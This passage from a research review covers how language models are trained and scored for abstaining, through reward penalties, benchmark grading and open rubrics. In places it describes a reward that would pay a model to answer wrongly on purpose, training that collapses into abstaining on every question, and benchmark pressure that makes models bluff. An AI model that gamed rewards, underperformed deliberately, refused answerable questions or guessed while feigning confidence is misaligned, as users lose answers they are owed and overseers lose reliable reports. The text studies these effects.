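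For the other three rewards, the untrained Qwen with the extra option scores about 9 points higher than the trained model at the penalty each reward implies. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a score could easily be off by that much. Still, these results support only the claim that a higher reward made Qwen abstain more, not that training improved it at every setting.

How often the trained model abstains depends on its starting point as well as the reward. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of Granite to answer "I don't know", either on a random 30% of the questions or on those that the original model got wrong. With the same reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions without this fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning with the random labels and 7% after fine-tuning with the labels based on its mistakes.

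### When the model never tries abstaining

The results differed on competition-style mathematics, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing an option. Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 (*t* = 0.375) raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute the lack of abstention to insufficient exploration. Reinforcement learning can only make a response more probable if the model sometimes produces it, and untrained Granite wrote "I don't know" in about one reply in 3,300. With eight responses to each question, only about one question in 400 would include an abstention to reward. The model chose "I don't know" much more often on the medical questions because it was one of the listed options.

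Fine-tuning on random "I don't know" labels before reinforcement learning solved the exploration problem. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining (*t* = 0.25), the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the other 39%. Jha and colleagues point out that wrong answers fell by half compared with the untrained model. But the model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Per 100 questions, abstaining therefore removed 31 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if L is above about 3.9, but the reward implied an L of one third.

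Fine-tuning on labels based on the model's own mistakes gave worse results. With an abstention reward of −0.95 (*t* = 0.025), the fine-tuned model answered almost everything, and only 27% of its answers were right. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 96% of the problems and got about half of the rest wrong. The model learned to write "I don't know", but the labels seem to have damaged both its mathematics and its ability to choose when to abstain.

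### Rewards that depend on the question

A single reward for abstaining applies the same *t* to every question. Wei and colleagues also tried varying the reward by question. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and classed the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. For those questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1, so *t* was effectively 1. The other questions kept the usual ternary reward.

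This extra information made the model slightly worse, lowering the CRAG score from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues think the labels went out of date, because they described the model before training. Under the ternary reward, each new group of responses already gives a current estimate of what the model knows. The extra labels did help when the ordinary questions used a right-or-wrong reward, where nothing else encouraged abstention.

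Two methods from 2026, AWA-RL and TIAR, both adapt the incentive to the question. TIAR (trajectory-informed advantage reweighting) keeps the error penalty at 1 and instead changes how much weight responses receive in the update.

Abstain-R1, also from 2026, adds a reward for clarification after the model abstains. For the blackboard problem, a useful reply would point out that the starting number is missing. Song and colleagues' reward requires only a plain "I don't know", so a model could receive it on every unanswerable problem without noticing any flaw. If the full reward requires naming the missing detail, a model that abstains on everything receives a lower reward. Naming the detail also gives the user something to act on, which Wen and colleagues recommend. However, a person or another model has to check whether the explanation is correct.

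### How a correct penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything

Granite's total abstention wasn't unique. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes a diagnostic in which a reward of 0.1 for abstaining led a model to abstain on all 400 test tasks. Setting the reward too high could explain this, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue that it can happen even when the penalty is exactly what the developer wants. Chow's rule identifies the best policy for a given L, but they argue that training may not reach it.

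Reinforcement learning usually includes a term that keeps the model close to its original version. It subtracts a small multiple, β, of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Many developers expect this term, which Che and colleagues call the anchor, to prevent extreme changes.

**Answering everything loses points on average.** This happens when the model's average chance of being right is below *t*. For the ten example questions, answering all of them has an expected score of −6.6 at L = 3, so the condition holds, but 1.7 at L = 1, so it doesn't. Training on each question raises or lowers the model's tendency to answer in proportion to the expected score from answering it, (1 + L)(*p* − *t*), where *p* is the chance of being right. At L = 3, these scores total 2.0 for questions 1 to 4, which raise the tendency, and −8.6 for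 the other six, which lower it.

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question affects its answers to others. If each question had its own setting, the model would become more likely to answer questions 1 to 4 and less likely to answer the others, and it would end up following Chow's rule except on questions very close to the threshold. In the extreme case where all ten questions share one setting, the total push is −6.6 and the model becomes less likely to answer even question 1, although answering it earns 0.8 points on average.

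Che and colleagues treat a model's tendency to answer a question as a shared baseline plus a multiple of a confidence signal between 0 and 1, which gives the model some ability to tell questions apart. Because the signal is at most 1, a model with a very low baseline can answer the questions it is confident about only if the multiple becomes very large, which takes a long time to learn.

**Abstaining is a separate action.** The model either answers or abstains, and it learns from an answer's reward only when it answers. Let *v* be the tendency to answer, so that the probability of answering is σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), and let *v*₀ be its value in the original model. The combined push on *v* for a question is

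σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × [(1 + L)(*p* − *t*) − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first term in the square brackets comes from the reward and the second from the anchor, which pulls *v* back towards *v*₀. Both are multiplied by the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. This product is 0.25 when the model answers 50% of the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. So as the model approaches total abstention, it almost stops learning that some questions are worth answering, and the pull back towards the original model fades at the same rate.

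The anchor doesn't penalize total abstention heavily either. If the original model answers 88% of the time, the KL divergence at total abstention is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range of β, so the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question. On the ten example questions at L = 3, a model that answers 88% of the time regardless of the question loses 0.58 points per question, so abstaining on everything scores better even after the penalty. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would prevent this collapse, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but standard training doesn't use the reversed form.

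The training curve can look like steady improvement even as the model moves towards total abstention. The average reward starts below zero and rises towards it, with the gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. In theory, total abstention isn't permanent, since questions worth answering still slightly raise the probability of answering, but recovery can take far longer than a normal training run.

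The first premise fits the results for Granite, whose accuracy on the medical questions was about 47%. Granite answered nearly everything when *t* was 0.25 or 0.375, abstained on 78% of the questions when *t* was 0.5, and abstained on all of them when *t* was 0.65. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, above every threshold in the sweep, and it never collapsed. TruthRL's collapse with the rule-based grader also fits, because that grader lowers the measured accuracy. But a model that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones should also abstain on everything in these conditions, so the pattern doesn't establish the mechanism that Che and colleagues describe.

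Che and colleagues also use AA-Omniscience to estimate how many leading models penalty training might affect. The test's scores can't show whether the first premise holds, because they don't measure how often a model would have been right on the questions where it abstained. But nearly every model had a negative score when the test came out, and Che and colleagues argue that a negative score implies penalty training would initially push the model to abstain more. This assumes that each model abstains when its confidence falls below a sharp threshold, which they acknowledge is unproven. The argument also doesn't establish how much abstention would increase.

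### How group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO can also change the effective penalty for a wrong answer from the L the developer chose, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions, each with reward 0, and one wrong answer, with reward −L. If L is 9, the average reward is −9/8 = −1.125 and the standard deviation is about 2.98, so the wrong answer's advantage is (−9 + 1.125)/2.98 ≈ −2.65. If L is 1, the average is −0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the advantage is again −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65 for either L, so in these groups GRPO penalizes a wrong answer as strongly as it rewards a right one.

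When a group seldom contains more than one answer, a wrong answer counts exactly as much as a right one, so the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5, whatever penalty L the developer chose. At L = 4.5, for example, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 0.82, but once it rarely answers, GRPO encourages it to answer any question with a chance above 0.5. When answers are common, GRPO discourages answering questions with a chance between 0.5 and 0.82, so the model can settle at answering them about once per group. The group size then determines how often the model answers these questions, and L has little effect.

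Even when answers are not rare, if a group contains only two distinct rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. L therefore affects the update only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. A model that usually gives the same answer to a question rarely produces such a group. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found that changing TruthRL's reward barely changed its coverage, though Wei and colleagues' own sweep did produce a clear response.

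When every response in a group earns the same reward, some training systems discard the group and sample a new one. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. The remaining groups produce larger updates, but the system has to generate proportionally more responses to find them.

### Testing the argument on Qwen2.5

Che and colleagues tested the theory on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using short factual questions. They set L to 4.5, which makes *t* about 0.82. They built the training mixture to satisfy the first premise. The model's measured accuracy was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the other 20%. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "abstain", so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering.

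The model should have kept answering easy questions, but it stopped answering them almost immediately. On 500 easy questions held out of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. After 8,000 steps it was at most 0.00002. The model hadn't forgotten the answers, because when forced to answer, it got 94% to 97% of these questions right throughout training.

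A control run to test the role of shared parameters was identical except that the hard questions' rewards no longer affected the update. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones in the main runs. By the end of those runs, the reward contributed nothing to the update and the anchor almost nothing, as the theory predicts.

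Most of the change improved the score. After correcting for grading errors, Che and colleagues estimate average accuracy on the mixture at about 46%, so answering everything would lose about 2 points per question at L = 4.5. Abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easy questions, at about 95% accuracy, would score about 0.15. The collapse to abstaining on everything therefore scored only slightly less than answering the easy questions, but users would have lost every correct answer.

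In its single run, the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. Its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By step 8,000 the median was back to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many of the easy questions. The recovery agrees with the theory, which describes a long but temporary plateau. The collapse might therefore not matter to a developer who can train for long enough and knows to keep going.

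These tests don't cover group normalisation in a full model, because the full-model runs used a method that subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues tested normalisation on a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model. When answers were rare, the update did not depend on L, at L = 1, 4 and 9. The point at which this began moved by a factor of 3.8 when the group size grew from 64 to 256, compared with a predicted factor of 4.

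### Training confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose to fix this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. At deployment, the system withholds the answer if *c* is below the threshold *t*. Since every response contains an answer, training always includes feedback on whether the model was right, and no vanishing factor can remove both forces.

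The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − *c*)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the value of being right. The part after α × Y is the Brier score, turned round so that higher is better. It is a strictly proper score, meaning that the model maximises its expected reward only by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, and claiming certainty earns 0.70.

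Used alone as a reward, the Brier score would encourage a model to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. A calibrated model with a 0.3 chance of being right earns 0.79 on average, but it would earn 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. Adding a reward of α = 2 for correct answers, as Che and colleagues did, removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then earns 1.39 on average while the deliberate failure still earns 1.

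Damani and colleagues had already trained models on a reward of correctness plus a Brier score in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Wei and colleagues write this reward as Y − (*c* − Y)², which is the formula above with α = 1, minus a constant. Che and colleagues argue that α should be strictly greater than 1, because at α = 1 a model that is always wrong on a question and reports a confidence of 0 has no incentive to improve. Any confidence above 0 restores the incentive.

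Wei and colleagues object that a model trained to report confidence still answers every question, so it will give false answers about things it doesn't know. This objection holds if the user sees every answer, but the operator can withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold, as in conformal abstention. The operator can also move the threshold, as with the cut-offs described earlier.

With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of the easy questions in the tests rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Its ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.27 to 0.22, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by reporting 0.5 every time. The larger model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05, though again in a single run.

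In these runs, a small added function computed the confidence from the model's internal state after the question. Che and colleagues haven't tested a model that writes its confidence in words, as Damani and colleagues' approach requires. They cite evidence that such reports are more closely related to how committed a model is to its answer than to whether the answer is right.

The collapse argument has similar gaps, and it comes from a preprint. The full-model tests cover one model family, a training mixture designed to produce the effect, and a format in which the first symbol decides whether to abstain. The proof doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, which can reason for several paragraphs before writing "I don't know".

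TruthRL is the main evidence that collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues reply that TruthRL uses L = 1, where group normalisation can't change the penalty, and that its training questions may not have satisfied the first premise, especially when the model could consult web pages. The results without web pages are harder to explain this way. Qwen2.5-7B trained with a right-or-wrong reward got only 35% of the CRAG questions right, so answering all of them would have lost points at L = 1. Trained with the ternary reward, the same model still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. Either the model could separate the questions well enough to avoid the shared downward push, or something about free-form responses weakens that push.

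## Who decides what a wrong answer costs

Every method in the previous section that rewards abstention needs a value for the error penalty L, and most of the researchers chose 1 or tried a few values. Kalai and colleagues argue that the makers of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, have in effect chosen 0. They posted the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, so the paper partly gives a developer's view of the pressures on developers.

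### How benchmarks could teach guessing

The argument has four steps:

1. The most influential benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.
2. On such a test, the best policy is always to guess.
3. Developers use the scores to choose training data, training methods and the model they release.
4. Development therefore favours models that guess. A method that prevents hallucinations by abstaining also lowers accuracy, so it looks like a step backwards.

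Kalai and colleagues conclude that writing more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because a good result on one of them is outweighed by lower scores on other benchmarks. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

The second step is Chow's rule with L = 0, and it holds however unsure the model is.

The paper also explains where the errors come from. It compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true, on a test that is half true statements and half random false ones. For a pretrained model that is calibrated in a weak sense, the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate on the judging test. The earlier birthday example rests on this result, which makes some errors unavoidable in pretraining. But as OpenAI stresses in its summary, a finished model can still avoid them by abstaining. The benchmark argument is meant to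 explain why later training doesn't teach the model to abstain.

### The survey of benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Two of them, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are also benchmarks.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining | Benchmarks that give some |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH | WildBench |
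| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | none |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | none |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations, so a made-up answer could score higher than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which further encourages bluffing.

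Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues picked them for their influence. HELM contains hundreds of tests, including one on social bias in which "unknown" is often the correct answer, but few people look past its main table. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. The lack of credit for abstaining also matters less on some tests. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, so there is no fact for the model to be unsure of. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes the same zero credit on four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

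Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error doesn't penalise wrong answers. A model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

### Do the scores cause the guessing?

The survey supports the claim about grading, and Chow's rule supports the claim about guessing. The claim that scores then shape the models has less support. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of these benchmarks. This shows that developers care about the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores made their models guess.

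Some of their own figures show that developers can resist the pressure. When they ran two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions and o4-mini on 3%. OpenAI built both models while right-or-wrong benchmarks dominated the leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions. So some developers have been willing to accept the lower scores that these benchmarks give cautious models.

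The link is stronger when developers use the same scoring as a training reward. Song, Wei and their colleagues found in their experiments that a right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention. Ravikumar therefore distinguishes a benchmark's effect on which finished models look best from its effect as training data. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, often serves both purposes. He cites Yin and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call tools that weren't available, even though GSM8K involves no tools. The reward may have taught the models a general habit of always producing something, but internal changes unrelated to abstention could also explain the result.

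### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues take the idea of penalising errors from earlier work, citing Chow's 1970 paper. Their addition is to tell the model. They call a question open rubric if it makes clear to the model how errors and abstentions will score. For L = 3, the added instruction might read:

> A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0, so answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right.

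For ordinary accuracy, the instruction tells the model that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess if unsure.

A model that isn't given the penalty has to use one policy for every penalty, and no single policy is best for the ten example questions at both L = 1 and L = 3. With the penalty, it can answer six questions at L = 1 and four at L = 3. Some human exams, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams, publish their deductions for wrong answers so that candidates can decide when to guess.

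An open rubric at L = 0 also makes accuracy comparisons fairer to cautious models. When nobody told the models how they would be scored, o4-mini scored 20.6% on accuracy and GPT-5-mini scored 16.0%. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. Only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so it had missed few correct answers by abstaining, but enough to put it behind a model that gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A benchmark maker could adopt this rubric by adding one sentence to each question, without choosing a penalty.

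### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The method was a consistency check:

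1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions when the models weren't told how they would be scored, calculated from the reported scores.

| | Without the check: right / wrong / abstained | With the check: right / wrong / abstained | The check pays if L is above about |
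|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 0.3 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, and it is worth using for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good. But it lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it.

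Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The next table gives the average score per question, without and with the check.

| | L = 0, stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
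| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so the gains there come from asking the model to pick the better of its two answers instead. A developer could do the same on any accuracy benchmark today.

The middle column matters more for the policy question. The check also helped at L = 1 when the models didn't know the penalty, so deducting points for errors would have been enough for a benchmark maker to encourage its use. The open rubric also improved the models' own decisions. Telling them that L was 1 raised their scores without the check by 0.03 to 0.20.

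Without the check, all four models scored below zero at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, even though the rule was in the question, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong at L = 3, and more than a tenth at L = 9. At L = 3, a calibrated model that answered only when it was at least 75% sure would have a selective risk of just 12.5% in the ten-question example.

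### Do models respond to the size of the penalty?

The open-rubric proposal depends on models abstaining more often when the stated stakes are higher. They did so to some extent in the SimpleQA experiment, where Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one.

Other tests have found a weaker response. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) introduced RiskEval, which changes the stated penalty but not the model. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty grew. Scores improved when the researchers replaced the models' own decisions with a threshold on the confidence the models stated in words.

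A model with a flat response, which answers six of the ten example questions whatever the penalty, gets the best possible score at a penalty of L = 1. At L = 9, it scores −6.0 when it could have scored 0.5.

The same review describes a 2025 multiple-choice test in which leading models declined more often as the penalty rose but still fell short of the best possible score. They did better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Combining these steps therefore seems to be part of the difficulty. The confidence estimates are another part. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states the threshold in the prompt and scores a right answer 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, which leads to the same decisions as a penalty of L. As the paper notes, a scoring rule can make abstaining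 the better choice but can't ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

Wording can also matter more than the number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites three other papers from 2026 on this:

- Zong and colleagues found that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made the coverage of Llama 3 8B collapse.
- Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions.
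- Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

Some of the improvement in the SimpleQA experiment at a stated L of 1 may come from mentioning abstention at all, and the models might have improved almost as much with no number in the prompt. Comparing the rubric with an instruction that permits abstaining but names no penalty would separate the effect of mentioning abstention from the effect of stating the penalty.

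Training hasn't clearly fixed the problem. The review reports that when Wu and colleagues (2025) put *t* in the prompt during reinforcement learning, the model's decisions remained insensitive to it. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained on many stated penalties responded only weakly to them. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better, and at high penalties these models beat an external cut-off. A user would then have to choose a model to match the stakes, because stating them in the prompt wouldn't be enough.

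### Users don't write rubrics

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could follow every stated rubric and still guess freely in ordinary conversation, because open-rubric tests don't cover what to do when no rubric is given.

They answer that people cope with the same situation, guessing in exams but not when a friend asks for directions. Claude Opus 4.5 already behaves somewhat like this. It abstained on a third of the SimpleQA questions without instructions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. So it guessed right on roughly a quarter of the questions it had declined, which is low enough to justify abstaining at L = 1.

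However, this shows only that a developer can build a cautious default alongside a guessing mode. Open rubrics remove one reason not to build that default, because a cautious model no longer loses on accuracy, but they don't reward it. Tests that deduct points without announcing the penalty, such as AA-Omniscience, do measure the default, so they complement open-rubric tests. A company that builds a product on a language model could also state the penalty in the standing instructions that accompany every user's question, though this would help only to the extent that the model responds to the number.

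### Why 1?

A penalty of 1 is easy to explain, but there is no particular reason to choose it for medicine or trivia. Kalai and colleagues say that the 50% threshold it implies isn't right everywhere, but is arguably better than the present 0%. Ravikumar treats the threshold as a decision for the leaderboard's designer, and shows how much the choice matters by rescoring old SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, four of which are enough to show the effect.

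| | Right | Wrong | Rank at L = 0 | Rank at L = 1 | Rank at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Claude 3 Sonnet rises from seventh to first as L increases from 0 to 2, although it answered only one question in eighteen correctly. It ranks first at L = 2 mainly because it abstained on 75% of the questions and so lost fewer points than the others. All eight models have negative scores at L = 1 and L = 2, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them all.

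Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking at many penalties, so that readers can use the one that matches how much a failure would harm them. The ranking depends only on *t*, so varying *t* from 0 to 1 covers every sensible set of rewards for right answers, errors and abstentions.

This kind of sweep is cheap because the benchmark maker collects the answers once and rescores them. It shows how each model's fixed behavior scores at each penalty, but not whether the model could adapt to the penalty. Testing that requires a new run for every stated penalty. The SimpleQA experiment, with four models and four penalties, cost $2,779.

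High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions and 57% of its virology questions. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. A perfect model that answers everything would score 0.95 at L = 0, 0.50 at L = 9, and 0 at L = 19, the same as a model that always abstains.

### Costs that differ by person and question

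A single L for a whole test also treats a wrong acronym and a wrong load limit for a lift as equally bad. Open rubrics avoid this by stating the stakes in the question. Even a made-up penalty that matches no real harm can then test whether a model adjusts to it. But this doesn't help a model that has to work out the stakes itself. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated rubric could measure that skill if their scores reflected the context, though they admit that assessing different harms is hard.

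*UtilityBench* (2026) addresses errors with different costs, and its review of earlier work explains why those costs are difficult to determine. The measure that Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024 can give each error its own weight, but someone must work out the weights first. People also disagree about them. The review cites cross-cultural research by Weber and Hsee (1998), which separates how risky people think something is from how they feel about risk once they perceive it. Two users could therefore want different thresholds for the same medical question while agreeing on every fact about it. Language models can produce judgements about the weights cheaply, but their agreement with people varies and they have systematic biases.

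Penalties also affect some users more than others. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it would get them wrong. Rewarding the model for abstaining is correct, but Swahili speakers get fewer answers, and an overall abstention rate hides that. He proposes that leaderboards report abstention rates and accuracy on answered questions for each language or group, using questions of matched difficulty. If a model abstains more for one group than for another on equally hard questions, the problem is how it decides when to answer. Jones and colleagues found that a single cut-off widened gaps between groups in image classifiers, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

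### Would developers respond?

Even if benchmarks changed, developers might keep optimising for something else. Ravikumar raises a related objection to his own position, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already made their models better at abstaining by training them for honesty, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. If that training is enough, benchmarks don't need new scoring.

He replies that this training works when a model detects its own uncertainty, but conjectures that it doesn't work when the model is confident in a wrong answer. He says he would give up the claim that new scoring is necessary if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a test like AbstentionBench, restricted to questions that can't be answered from the information given to the model.

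The conjecture is untested, and it isn't clear that penalties in benchmarks would reduce confident errors either. A model that is 95% sure of a false date should still answer if the penalty L is below 19. Penalties can reduce such errors only indirectly, if they lead developers to train for better confidence estimates.

HELM introduced calibration alongside accuracy years ago, and AbstentionBench measures abstention directly, but Ravikumar observes that neither has changed what the most-watched leaderboards reward. He recommends first publishing penalised scores next to the old ones, then making them the headline scores once they are shown to change the rankings in ways that matter. He also warns that a test requiring a special abstention format would favour models whose companies can retrain them to produce it over openly released models that others test as they are.

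Some recent changes point the other way. Anthropic reports a penalised score for its models, and Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall index. Google's two Gemini 4 models now give very few wrong answers on that test. Developers may be responding to the new scores, but they could just as well be responding to customers who complain about made-up facts, and the results don't show which.

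### Who sets the price now

Several groups currently choose L for the same model, mostly without consulting one another.

| Who chooses | How | Penalty L | Threshold *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of most benchmarks | Right-or-wrong grading | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Ranking of outcomes in its Model Spec | Any value above 0 | Anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Anthropic | Net score in a system card | 1 | 0.5 |
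| Artificial Analysis | Omniscience Index | 1 | 0.5 |
| A company deploying a model | Confidence cut-off, for example 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| A user | Instruction in the prompt | Any, if the model follows it | Any |

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Its December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, mostly OpenAI employees, call this ranking vague. It rules out L = 0, the penalty that most benchmarks use, but allows any positive penalty. A model that abstains when it is 99% sure and one that guesses when it is 1% sure could therefore both comply with it.

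Anthropic is more specific about the penalty. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, uses a net score that sets L to 1, as the Omniscience Index does. That penalty suits a quiz better than a question about drug doses. Neither company's document varies the penalty by use, at least in the parts that Kalai and colleagues cite.

Deployers, the companies that build products on a model, know the most about the stakes. If they can get a usable confidence score, they can act on that knowledge by setting a cut-off. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) says a system that extracts terms from medical text should be strict, because abstaining does little harm there, while one that answers customers' questions can be looser, because abstaining does more harm. It gives the best error target as the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error.

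Deployers have to be careful how they apply this ratio. If sending a question to a person costs a quarter as much as a wrong answer, the ratio is 0.25, which corresponds to L = 3. Chow's rule uses this ratio as a limit on each answer's own chance of being wrong, and under it the model answers four of the ten example questions for an expected score of 2.0. If the deployer instead uses it to limit the error rate among all the answers given, the model answers seven, including one it is more likely to get wrong than right, and the expected score falls to 0.
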